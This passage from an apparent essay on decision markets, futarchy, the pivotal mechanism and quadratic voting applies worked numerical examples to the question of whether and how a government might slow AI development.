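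The government can only take one of the two paths, so nobody ever finds out whether the forecast for the other was right.

### Two coins

In 2025 a critic of futarchy used a market on two coins to show how refunds distort prices. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts cost more, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds the contracts on the other. Coin A's contracts should cost more because it is slightly more likely to land heads, but coin B's contracts traded at $0.90.

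The traders had good reason to pay so much for coin B, because somebody might discover which kind of coin it was before the market closed. If it was the bad kind, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A, and anyone who had bought B would get a refund.

Let x be the price of a contract on coin B, and c the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if the coin is bad. With a good coin, the buyer gains 1 – x. With a bad one, the buyer loses x unless the refund comes. The buyer breaks even when

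0.59 × (1 – x) – 0.41 × (1 – c) × x = 0

which gives

x = 0.59 / (1 – 0.41c)

| Chance of a refund if coin B is bad (c) | Break-even price of coin B | Chance that the coin finally flipped lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 | 59% |
| 25% | $0.66 | 65% |
| 50% | $0.74 | 71% |
| 84% | $0.90 | 80% |
| 100% | $1.00 | 84% |

A refund chance of just over 4% is enough to make coin B worth more than coin A. The observed price of $0.90 corresponds to a refund chance of 84%. That price is 31 percentage points too high as a forecast of how often coin B lands heads.

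The last column, which is more favourable to futarchy, shows how often the flip succeeds if the organiser uses coin B unless someone exposes it as bad. Whenever the formula prices B above $0.60, this policy succeeds more often than always flipping coin A. The high price therefore reflects the real value of keeping a gamble open while people investigate it.

The choice goes wrong when traders overestimate the chance that a bad coin will be exposed. Suppose coin B had only a 30% chance of being good and traders thought a bad coin had a 90% chance of being exposed. They would pay up to $0.81. If nobody then looked at the coin, the organiser would flip a 30% coin instead of a 60% one.

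### When the decision itself is news

The secret in that market was about the coin. A government's decision can also reveal something about the world that affects the outcome but was not caused by the decision.

Suppose the risk from AI is either severe or mild, with equal probability. The table shows the resulting welfare index in each case.

| | Severe risk | Mild risk |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues | 50 | 90 |
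| The government slows it | 60 | 92 |

Slowing down is better in both cases, by 6 points on average. Now suppose officials have secret test results, and they slow development 80% of the time when the risk is severe and 20% when it is mild. A trader who hears that the government has slowed development will conclude that the risk is probably severe. The slowdown contract is therefore worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 92, or 66.4 cents. By the same reasoning, the "continue" contract is worth 82 cents.

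The market thus makes the slowdown look 15.6 points worse than carrying on, although slowing down helps in every case. The traders haven't made a mistake, because one who knew that slowing down gives an average index of 76, and paid 76 cents for the contract, would lose 9.6 cents on average whenever the bet went ahead. The price is an estimate of how well off the country is likely to be if we hear that the government has slowed down, which statisticians call a conditional quantity. The government needs to know the causal quantity, which is how much better off a slowdown would make the country.

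News about rivals can distort the prices in either direction. A government might slow down because its spies report that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model, or because the nearest competitor has fallen so far behind that waiting is safe. If traders cannot tell which reason applies, their prices will reflect some mixture of the two.

### Paying for honest forecasts of untried options

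Hanson's refund rule also gives traders a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit.

| | Forecast before the last expert trades | What the expert believes | What the expert gains by saying |
|---|---|---|---|
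| Solar makes a profit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind makes a profit | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The market rewards experts for improving the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The expert then earns nothing, because they agreed with the wind forecast and the exchange cancels the solar market, where they had a valuable correction to make. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the solar correction, but the company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

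Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had found this flaw in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no payment rule can make honesty an expert's uniquely best choice. This is because an expert gains nothing from being accurate about an option that nobody will try.

Chen and colleagues fix this by having the company choose by lottery, with every option given some chance, and having the exchange divide each payment by the chance of the option chosen. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5%. The honest expert's solar correction now counts only one time in 20 but pays 20 times as much when it does, so it still earns 2/9, or 0.22, on average. The lie about wind now costs the expert 0.32 on average, which is more than the solar correction earns.

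They compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives extra weight to the questions he is less likely to mark.

The decision-maker can set the chance of taking the better-looking option as close to 100% as they like, but not at 100%. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), which builds the same repair out of tradable contracts, traders don't need to know the odds in advance, only to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The repair also removes the distortion in the slowdown example, provided that officials make the final choice by a draw with known odds. The distortion returns if they overrule the draw because of what they secretly know.

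Other designs avoid the lottery by changing who forecasts what:

- In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously without seeing one another's reports. Nobody can be sure which choice will result, and under certain conditions this uncertainty does the work of the lottery.
- *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete for a fixed pot while the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each option. Talking down the best option doesn't help, because an honest competitor's forecast will still get it chosen.
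- *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) asks for forecasts of a stand-in for the outcome and chooses on the basis of those.

None of these is a public market where anyone can see the price and trade against it. Brown and McCormick still thought that using market prices to make real decisions was a hard problem in general.

A decision-maker who rejects lotteries can still learn a little from an expert. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a firm that always follows its expert's recommendation can reward honesty about which option is best and how well it will turn out on average, but not about any other feature of the result, such as the chance of a particular accident. Paying for such details encourages the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes, and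 a bad option always leads to the same poor one. Under a standard accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 1/4 for the best option and 1 for the bad one. An AI policy adviser scored this way might prefer a total ban to a flexible slowdown, because the results of a ban are easier to forecast.

Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to succeed, so they recommend the best option. If the firm offers shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what they think a share is worth, which reveals how well they expect the project to do. With several experts, the firm must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

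### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the distortion, which he calls "decision selection bias", exists, but regards it as uncommon and fixable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to the recent criticism, he recalls discussing it in a 1999 talk and two 2006 papers. The papers proposed allowing trades by people with access to the decision-makers' information, and announcing the timing of the decision just before it happens.

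Both remedies aim to make prices reflect everything the decision depends on before it is made, so that traders learn nothing new from the decision itself. In the slowdown example, officials who had seen the secret results would trade on them, and before the government acted, prices would reflect whether the risk was severe. This is difficult for AI because governments classify such results and laboratories forbid their staff to bet on them.

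Letting the market make the decision removes the influence of officials' secrets, but traders have private information too. One critic imagines a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would slightly harm national welfare. If traders believe that the market approves such extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, the contract for "we build the bull" becomes a bet on a strong economy and costs more than the alternative, so the market approves the bull. A trader who knows that the bull is wasteful cannot profit by trading on that knowledge, because the contract does pay out when the economy is strong.

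The same reasoning could lead to the rejection of a useful emergency measure, since people expect it to be approved only in a crisis. In the critic's own model, the distortion is largest when traders are least certain about current conditions. It shrinks as they come to agree, but the market then also provides less new information.

Hanson's emphasis on timing raises a further problem. If the outcome is obvious just before the decision, the decision reveals nothing new, but everyone also knows which bets the exchange will refund, so nobody has much reason to correct the price of the option that is about to lose. A lottery avoids both problems, and Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions would work. To limit the harm from random decisions, *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise accept, because randomly leaving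 things alone does much less harm than randomly adopting changes.

How well this works depends on which bets the exchange settles. In the slowdown example, suppose a lottery blocks 5% of planned slowdowns. If the exchange settles every bet, the slowdown contract is still worth 66.4 cents and the "continue" contract falls only from 82 cents to 80.9, so prices still wrongly favour continuing. If the exchange instead settles "continue" contracts only when the lottery has blocked a slowdown, and refunds them otherwise, they are worth 58 cents and prices correctly favour slowing down. This comparison is fair because the blocked slowdowns come from the same alarming circumstances as the ones that go ahead.

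### Buying a decision with bets that rarely settle

Distorting the price is cheap when bets settle only after a lottery, because nearly all bets are refunded. Hanson's critics illustrate this with a government choosing between two contractors, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy. Honest Little Guy would do better work, but Pork has more money. In 1% of cases, a coin toss picks the contractor, and bets settle only in those cases. In the other 99%, officials look at the prices and choose the contractor with the higher price about 80% of the time.

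If Pork buys enough contracts to keep its own price higher, it wins the work through the officials' choice in 79.2% of cases. Its bets settle only when the coin toss picks Pork, which happens in 0.5% of cases. Pork could therefore risk losing about 158 times what the work is worth to it and still break even, or $158 million for work worth $1 million. This somewhat overstates Pork's advantage, because officials would sometimes have chosen Pork anyway. Allowing for that lowers the figure to about 119 times.

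An honest trader who wanted to correct the price would have to match Pork's spending and lock up the money, and would almost always get it back without a profit.

The calculation leaves out the second half of Chen and colleagues' repair, which divides payments by the 0.5% chance and so makes every gain and loss 200 times larger. Pork's expected loss and the expected reward for correcting the price are then the same as in a market where all bets settle. But the sponsor has to guarantee the larger payments. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* points out that small probabilities mean highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the sponsor. In the sponsored market with b at $1 million, the maximum loss would rise from $693,000 to about $139 million. If the coin toss decided 5% of cases instead of 1%, the maximum loss would fall to about $28 million,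 but the government would leave five times as many decisions to chance.

### A trial with grants

Optimism, a blockchain project that awards grants to software built on its network, tried futarchy in 2025. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest between a decision market and the project's usual grants council. Each chose five of the same 22 applicants, and every chosen applicant received one grant of 100,000 of the project's tokens, even if both chose it. The goal was to increase the value of the assets people had deposited with the applicants across a group of related blockchains. Forecasters used play money to predict how much this value would increase for each applicant over 84 days if it received a grant.

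After removing 4,122 suspected bots, the organisers counted 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Almost nine in ten were new to Optimism's governance. The market and the council agreed on two of their five choices. Deposits at the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more in total than deposits at the council's.

Most of that difference came from one applicant, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two applicants that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all those chosen by either method. The two methods differed on only three choices each, so one lucky pick could determine which method did better.

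The forecasts were poor. They predicted total growth of $239 million for the market's five choices, about $200 million more than occurred. Both methods ranked the applicant Rocket Pool first or second, and the market's forecast was that it would gain $59 million. It gained nothing, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits counted. Forecasters had little to lose because they used play money, and applicants could trade in the markets that decided their own grants.

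The comparison group was weak too. A participant from the council said the council had received little more than a list of names, and admitted leaving some votes blank. The participant suggested that applicants chosen at random would be a better comparison. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to follow its usual process, and that any change was the council's decision.

Even a clear win for the market would not have shown whether the grants caused growth. The forecasters were asked to predict growth only with a grant, so an applicant could score well even if the money made no difference to it. A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tried to isolate the effect of the grants. The applicants ranked fifth and sixth by the market had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so the analysis treated funding near that line as if it were random.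 The grants seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how each applicant had been growing beforehand.

Ford had similar trouble in the mid-2000s, when employees traded on whether possible car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features whose price fell below its starting point never reached the required level of interest, yet traders kept paying for them. They may have reasoned that a feature Ford chose to test must have some merit. But the company may also have refunded some of those trades, which alone would explain the prices.

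### Proposals designed to pass

A working futarchy has to accept proposals from somewhere, and people can design proposals to exploit its decision rule. In 2026, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* described five ways to do this in an organisation with its own tradable token. The organisation adopts a proposal if traders value the token at least 2% more with the proposal than without it.

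| What the proposer does | Worked example | Why the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Promises useful work but does it only if opposition is strong | The payment is $300,000 and the work costs $180,000. If traders sell 4 million tokens, propping up the price costs $120,000. | Propping up the price is cheaper than doing the work |
| Asks for money that slightly harms every holder | The payment is $1 million. Propping up the price against 10 million tokens costs $400,000. | Too few holders mind enough to sell |
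| Applies before an important fact comes out | A $600,000 campaign has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000, an average loss of $280,000. | The price mostly reflects the cases where the news is good |
| Keeps the terms secret | A $750,000 package is worth $150,000. A sceptic who sees a 40% chance of a good hidden deal expects to lose $8,400 by selling. | Sceptics stay out of the market |
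| Threatens damage if the proposal fails | A $500,000 grant is worth $100,000. The threat cuts the token's value after a rejection from $1.00 to $0.965. | Rejection now looks worse than overpaying |

A threat is especially hard to deal with because it can sway the decision even when prices are accurate. An AI laboratory could announce that it will move its research abroad if the government slows development. If traders believe it, the price of the slowdown contract falls, making the government more likely to give in. A government might do better by refusing all such demands, so that nobody bothers to make them, but it can't do this if it must always choose the higher-priced option.

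The proposed defences rely on reviewers to reject vague proposals, insist on enforceable promises and penalise threats. These reviewers would have to be trustworthy, because they could approve their own proposals and block other people's. The analysis also recommends letting outsiders bet against a proposal, so that holders who don't want to sell are not the only ones who can oppose it. That conflicts with Oesterheld and Conitzer's warning about experts who profit from failure, and a designer would have to decide which danger is greater.

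One reader thought the attacks more theoretical than practical, because traders who see an organisation approve one abusive payment will expect more and mark the token down by much more than the payment. The reader reported valuing a token 5–10% lower if a proposal costing 1–2% passed. The reply was that the same rule applies to each proposal separately, so approving one does not cause the next to pass. If approval only reveals that the organisation was already easy to exploit, the extra discount is a case of selection bias.

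### A lottery over the pace of AI

A lottery that randomly blocks 5% of planned slowdowns loses little on average, at least in theory. In the worked example, slowing down gains 8.4 points on average in the circumstances where the government would do it, so the lottery loses 0.42 points per planned slowdown. But the prices are informative only if traders believe that the government would obey the draw. A president would have to tell the public that the markets strongly favoured slowing down, and that development would continue at full speed because of a random number. If traders expect the president to ignore the draw, they also expect that the exchange will never settle the "continue" bets, so the prices of those bets carry little information.

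Hanson's more limited lottery also assumes that doing nothing is safe. For AI, that assumption is disputed, and a random rejection would block action just when market prices gave the most cause for alarm.

Foreign rivals make the lottery even harder, because a government that offered to slow down in return for a rival's restraint would have to add that a random draw might cancel its side of the bargain. The slowdown contract also combines a forecast of what the slowdown would achieve with a forecast of whether rivals would follow. Separate contracts for each rival response would help to distinguish the two forecasts, but would spread the same traders over more markets.

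Decision markets are better suited to smaller choices that a government makes repeatedly, such as which safety projects to fund or which models to test first. If two applicants are nearly tied, a funder loses little by choosing between them at random and settling the bets on the result. Over many rounds, the funder would learn whether the forecasts were any good. A government could still consult the prices when deciding on the slowdown, treating them as correlations and asking what else a decision to slow down would reveal.

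The best-informed traders would often be the laboratories, which care far more about the decision than about their winnings. Chen and colleagues' repair assumes that experts have no stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes paying experts for what they lose when the decision goes against them, so that they have no reason to distort their forecasts. To apply this to a slowdown, the government would need to know what a year's delay would cost each laboratory, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

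## Paying people to report their values honestly

Voters, like laboratories, can have reasons to misreport their preferences, even in an ordinary ballot, once there are three options. Suppose 40% of voters want AI development to continue unchanged, 35% want a one-year slowdown, and 25% want a complete stop but prefer the slowdown to no change. If everyone votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins, development continues unchanged. The voters who want a stop would do better to vote for the slowdown, which would then win with 60%.

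Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* states the theorem for rules that pick one option from the voters' rankings without using chance, where voters may rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins.

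The reason is easiest to see in rules under which an option wins if most voters rank it first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Slow down | Stop | Continue |
| Ben | Stop | Continue | Slow down |
| Chen | Continue | Slow down | Stop |

Whatever the rule picks, one voter ranks it last and can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. If it picks "continue", Ana can put "stop" first. Two of the three voters then rank "stop" first, so it wins. Likewise, if it picks "stop", Chen can put "slow down" first, and if it picks "slow down", Ben can put "continue" first. Nisan's full proof extends the result to every other rule.

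Ben causes trouble here because he prefers both extremes to the compromise. Suppose instead that the options lie along a line, such as months of delay, and that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) sets out Hervé Moulin's theorem that nobody can then gain by misreporting their favourite if the rule chooses the median report. If Ana wants 18 months, Ben 3 and Chen none, the rule chooses 3. Ana could ask for 100 months and the median would still be 3. But the rule also chooses 3 however much Ana cares about a longer delay.

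### Charging for a changed outcome

People can use money to report how much they care about an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recalls that before 1970 economists generally thought people would never reveal what a public project was worth to them, so papers by Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 came as a surprise. William Vickrey had applied the same idea to auctions in 1961. In his auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the winner's own bid never sets the price.

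Clarke's version is the pivotal mechanism. Ana, Ben and Chen each report what the slowdown is worth to them, and the government slows development if the sum is above zero. It then works out what it would have decided if it left out each person's report in turn. Anyone whose report changed the decision is pivotal, and pays an amount equal to the net loss that the change imposes on the others.

| | True value | Sum of the others' reports | Decision without this person | Payment | Final result |
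|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | –40 | Continue | 40 | +10 |
| Ben | –30 | +40 | Slow down | 0 | –30 |
| Chen | –10 | +20 | Slow down | 0 | –10 |

To see why nobody gains by lying, let v be one person's true value and S the sum of everyone else's reports, which that person cannot affect.

If S is zero or negative, development continues unless this person's report changes the decision. Changing it costs the person –S, so they end up with v + S if the slowdown happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest report causes the slowdown exactly when v + S is above zero.

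If S is positive, the slowdown happens unless this person blocks it. Letting it happen is worth v, and blocking it costs S. Blocking is therefore better when v + S is below zero, which is exactly when an honest report blocks it.

So a person's report determines which of two results happens but doesn't change the price of either, and an honest report always leads to the result that is better for that person after payment. If Ana reported 1,000, she would still pay 40. If she reported 39, she would lose the slowdown and her net gain of 10. Ben could block the slowdown by reporting –60, but he would pay 40 to avoid a loss of 30.

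The mechanism can also handle three options. The values below fit the circular rankings in the first table, with "continue" as the zero point.

| | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +50 | +20 | 40 |
| Ben | 0 | –30 | +5 | 0 |
| Chen | 0 | –10 | –70 | 5 |
| Total | 0 | +10 | –45 | 45 |

The slowdown wins because it has the highest total. Chen now pays 5 because, without Chen's report, a stop would have beaten the slowdown by 25 to 20. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, worked through a similar example and pointed out that totals can tie but cannot form a cycle. The mechanism is consistent with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that people may rank outcomes in any order. Here each outcome includes a payment, and the mechanism relies on everyone preferring to pay less.

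### Two liars are enough

The proof covers one person lying alone. If Ben and Chen agree to report –100 each, the sum is –150 and development continues. Removing either report would still leave a sum of –50, so neither of them is pivotal and neither pays. Ben avoids a loss of 30 and Chen a loss of 10, while Ana misses out on a gain of 10.

Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, warned that any two people can get what they want this way, by announcing huge fictitious values. The pact is also fairly stable. If Chen went back to reporting –10, Ben would owe 40, but Chen would gain nothing because Ben's –100 is enough to block the slowdown. Someone who can register under two names could do the same thing without a partner.

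Tideman and Tullock accepted that coalitions could distort the result, but suspected that the mechanism was less vulnerable than most voting methods, especially when people vote on several issues at once. That may be true of a large electorate of strangers, but the leading AI laboratories are few, know one another and have similar reasons to oppose a slowdown, so they may find it easier to form a coalition.

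Green and Laffont suggested questioning only a random sample of the population, whose members would find it harder to collude. Sampling would also give each person questioned more reason to answer carefully. In a country of millions, one report almost never changes the decision, so people have little incentive to study the question or even to vote. In Green and Laffont's simulations, the best sample size for a population of 100 million was about 1,300 when the government had no prior reason to expect either a net gain or a net loss. There are too few frontier AI laboratories, however, to use sampling with them.

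### What the mechanism takes for granted

The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Ana before and after she pays 40. That is reasonable for small sums, but large payments change what people can afford. In Tideman and Tullock's example, a voter would pay $22 to get option B instead of C, and $32 to get A instead of B, but only $50 to get A instead of C. The two steps add up to $54, but paying for the first would leave the voter with less to spend on the second. No single set of dollar values for A, B and C can match all three amounts exactly.

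It also assumes that the slowdown's value to Ana doesn't depend on what Ben or Chen knows. But Ana's 50 is partly a forecast, and better information could lower it to 35, which would make the slowdown a net loss. If only Ben, who works at a laboratory, has that information, Ana honestly reports 50, the slowdown goes ahead, and Ana pays 40 for something worth 35. Ben would gladly have shared the information, but Ana can't tell whether Ben is sharing what he knows or trying to sway her report.

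Payments cannot generally fix this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work by Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu, who found that when bidders' information has several dimensions, in general no truthful mechanism always gives the object to the bidder who values it most. A government could reduce the problem by publishing the best available forecasts before asking people for their values.

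Finally, somebody has to collect Ana's 40 and carry out the decision. Green and Laffont require the government to be bound by the reports. If ministers might overrule the total, people have a reason to report whatever would influence the ministers. A legislature can write this commitment into law and use the tax authority to collect the money, but no institution has that power over both the United States and China.

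### Money that the group cannot keep

Splitting Ana's 40 between Ben and Chen, who seem the obvious recipients because they bear the losses, would give them a reason to exaggerate those losses. If Ben reports –39 instead of –30, the slowdown still passes by 1, Ana's payment rises to 49, and Ben's half rises from 20 to 24.5. But if Chen also exaggerates and reports –19, the sum falls to –8 and the slowdown fails.

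A cleverer way of sharing the money would not help. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) showed that every efficient mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies belongs to the family Groves proposed. Holmstrom (1979) proved the same for many narrower ranges of preferences. In all these mechanisms, each person pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus what the others gain from the decision.

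Suppose only Ana and Ben take part, with reports a and b. Ana pays f(b) minus Ben's gain, and Ben pays g(a) minus Ana's gain. For the payments to sum to zero, f(b) + g(a) must equal T(a, b), the total value of the decision. T(a, b) is a + b when that is positive and the slowdown goes ahead, and 0 otherwise. The budget can therefore balance in every case only if

T(10, 10) + T(–10, –10) = T(10, –10) + T(–10, 10)

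because both sides are the sum of f(10), f(–10), g(10) and g(–10). But the left side is 20 and the right side is 0. No choice of f and g can balance the budget every time, so truthfulness in dominant strategies, efficiency and budget balance cannot all hold together.

The surplus can be larger than the benefit of the decision. The slowdown creates a net gain of 10, but Ana pays 40. If the government burned that money, the three of them would be 30 worse off in total than if development had continued. The government can avoid this waste by giving the money to people outside the vote, if there are any whom the decision doesn't affect.

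Tideman and Tullock considered the surplus trivial in large groups. They estimated that if all US citizens voted on the federal budget of the day, the payments would total about $2,000. *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman 1983) tested the mechanism in smaller groups, of 10 to 60 people. The result differed from majority rule in about a tenth of decisions, and those changes improved efficiency by 2.25% of the net benefit of making the efficient decisions. The payments came to 3.04% of that benefit, so the groups would have done slightly worse than under majority rule if they had thrown the money away. A committee of five laboratories would probably lose a larger share.

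The d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet scheme balances the budget by charging each person the average loss their report would impose on others, given the others' likely values. The charge doesn't depend on what the others actually report, so the group can share the money without tempting anyone to lie. But the scheme works only if people agree on which values are likely and participation is compulsory.

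### Bargaining between rivals

Under the pivotal mechanism, Ben loses 30 and receives nothing. Abstaining wouldn't help, because the slowdown would still go ahead. Tideman and Tullock admitted that neighbours could use the mechanism to turn someone's house into a park, and expected people to want constitutional limits on such proposals. A state is in a stronger position than Ben because it can stay out and carry on developing AI. It will join only if someone compensates it for its losses, and it has a reason to exaggerate them.

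Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which the piano sale illustrated, limits how far bargaining can solve this. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the two valuations are independent and come from overlapping ranges. Then no mechanism can be truthful, voluntary, free of outside subsidy and certain to complete every worthwhile deal. This holds even for the weaker kind of truthfulness.

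Suppose a year's delay in China would be worth 60 to the United States and would cost China 40. A Groves mechanism could charge the United States 40, the cost China reports, and pay China 60, the value the United States reports. Neither could get a better price by lying. But someone else would have to supply the missing 20, which is the entire gain from the deal. Nisan explains that some subsidy is necessary for every worthwhile deal to go through. Within a country the treasury could pay it, but it is hard to think of an outsider who would pay it for the two largest economies.

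*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies the theorem to negotiations over renovating buildings, and argues that the question is which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it. Rival states cannot give up voluntary participation, so without a sponsor they have to accept that some worthwhile deals will fail.

This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the deals that failed in the piano example were those that offered the two sides the least gain. Hard bargaining could easily prevent a slowdown that offered both countries a modest benefit, but is less likely to prevent one that both considered vital. The theorem also doesn't apply when the ranges of possible values don't overlap. If both sides knew that a delay was worth at least 70 to the buyer and would cost the seller at most 60, they could agree on a price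 of 65 without revealing anything more. Joint research into the risks and costs of AI might therefore help the countries reach an agreement more than a better bargaining procedure would. All of this assumes that both sides would keep the agreement, which is a separate problem for treaties without an enforcer.

### Whose money counts

Suppose the values in the example are in thousands of dollars, and that Ana earns $1 million a year, Ben $60,000 and Chen $40,000. The slowdown is worth 5% of a year's income to Ana, but it costs Ben half a year's income and Chen a quarter. The mechanism approves it because the total is +$10,000. If an extra dollar matters more to people with less money, the slowdown probably does more harm than good.

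Green and Laffont avoided this problem by assuming that an extra dollar is equally valuable to everyone. Tideman and Tullock made their claims for the mechanism "subject to any given distribution of wealth".

Defenders of payments reply that equal votes are also seriously flawed. Posner and Weyl (2014) argue in *Voting Squared* that majority rule gives people an equal chance to influence the outcome but no extra weight to those with more at stake, so a majority that hardly cares can impose severe losses on a minority. Defenders also argue that governments should choose the policies that produce the most total value, and can use taxes to correct the distribution of wealth. Rich people also can't buy a decision cheaply under the pivotal mechanism, because anyone who changes the outcome pays the full net loss to everyone else.

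Relying on taxes means Ben and Chen may never be compensated. The mechanism cannot compensate them without encouraging them to exaggerate, so any compensation depends on a separate political decision.

The wealth objection is stronger in one respect for decisions about AI, because someone with $5,000 cannot offer much more than that to reduce the risk of being killed, while an investor can report a loss of millions. Large numbers of people can still outweigh a wealthy opponent. If a slowdown would cost a laboratory $20 billion, 200 million people who each valued the slowdown at just over $100 would win. But future generations cannot report anything, and a national vote leaves out foreigners.

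Many participants in Tideman's experiment liked being able to express how strongly they felt, but others firmly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

Equal budgets of tokens would remove the advantage of wealth. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) proposes a process with many rounds. In each round, participants choose how much weight to put on their preferences and pay tokens for the effect on others. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy, and only if the process converges, which Braverman does not prove in general. Equal budgets also give someone with a lot at stake in every decision no more overall influence than someone with little at stake in any.

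Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* that Vickrey's own warnings and later experience suggested the original scheme was usually impractical. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces how this line of research led to quadratic voting, which uses a fixed price list for votes instead of calculating each person's effect on the others.

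## Quadratic voting: buying votes at a rising price

In quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes on an issue as they like, but v votes cost v². One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Each vote costs more than the one before it, so the second adds 3 to the total and the fifth adds 9.

Suppose a voter has a stake of u in an outcome and believes that each vote shifts its probability by p. Then v votes are worth upv to the voter and cost v². The voter does best by buying until the gain from a little more voting, up, equals its extra cost, 2v. That gives

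v = up/2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, so adding up the votes leads to the same decision as adding up the stakes. The table shows this for Ana, Ben and Chen with p = 0.2, where each person's payment is split equally between the other two.

| | Stake in the slowdown | Votes | Pays | Receives | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | 5 for | 25 | 5 | +30 |
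| Ben | –30 | 3 against | 9 | 13 | –26 |
| Chen | –10 | 1 against | 1 | 17 | +6 |

The slowdown passes by one vote, and no money leaves the group. Unlike under the pivotal mechanism, Ben and Chen can safely share Ana's payment, because it depends only on her own votes.

Quadratic voting balances the budget but gives up truthfulness, because the right number of votes to buy depends on p, which is a guess about what everyone else will do. Ben is still worse off than if development had continued, as he was under the pivotal mechanism.

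This three-voter example illustrates only the arithmetic. If Ana knew that the others held four votes, she would buy just over four, for about 16. Ben would then find it worthwhile to buy a few more, and Ana would respond. The formula makes sense only when there are too many voters for anyone to predict the result this precisely.

### Why the price has to be quadratic

Suppose instead that every vote costs 4. At p = 0.2, a vote is worth 10 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 2 to Chen. Chen buys none. Ana and Ben gain on every vote, so they keep buying until their money runs out, and whichever of them has more money wins.

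If v votes cost v³ instead, voters buy until u × p equals 3v², so Ana buys 1.83 votes, Ben 1.41 and Chen 0.82. The slowdown fails by 0.40 votes, even though its total value is still +10. Ana's stake is five times Chen's, but she buys only 2.2 times as many votes. Steeper prices shrink these differences further, bringing the result closer to one person, one vote. Only a quadratic price makes the cost of the next vote rise in proportion to the number already bought, so that doubling a stake doubles the votes.

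The pivotal mechanism also leads to a quadratic price. In a large electorate, doubling a report doubles both the chance that it changes the outcome and the average loss to others when it does, so the average payment quadruples. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* that the d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet scheme, which charges people this average, approaches a quadratic price as the group grows. But the organiser of that scheme must adjust the charges for each new decision, while quadratic voting uses the same prices for every decision.

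### What happens in a large electorate

The derivation assumed that everyone faces the same p. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, showed that this assumption is false in equilibrium but that the mechanism still works in large electorates.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, N voters choose between two options. Stakes are limited in size and come independently from a distribution that everyone knows, but each voter knows only their own stake. Lalley and Weyl measure waste from 0, when every decision maximises total value, to 1, when every decision goes the wrong way. They proved that expected waste tends to zero as N grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same stake vote the same way. They also report that it generally falls in proportion to 1/N, so an electorate ten times larger wastes about a tenth as much.

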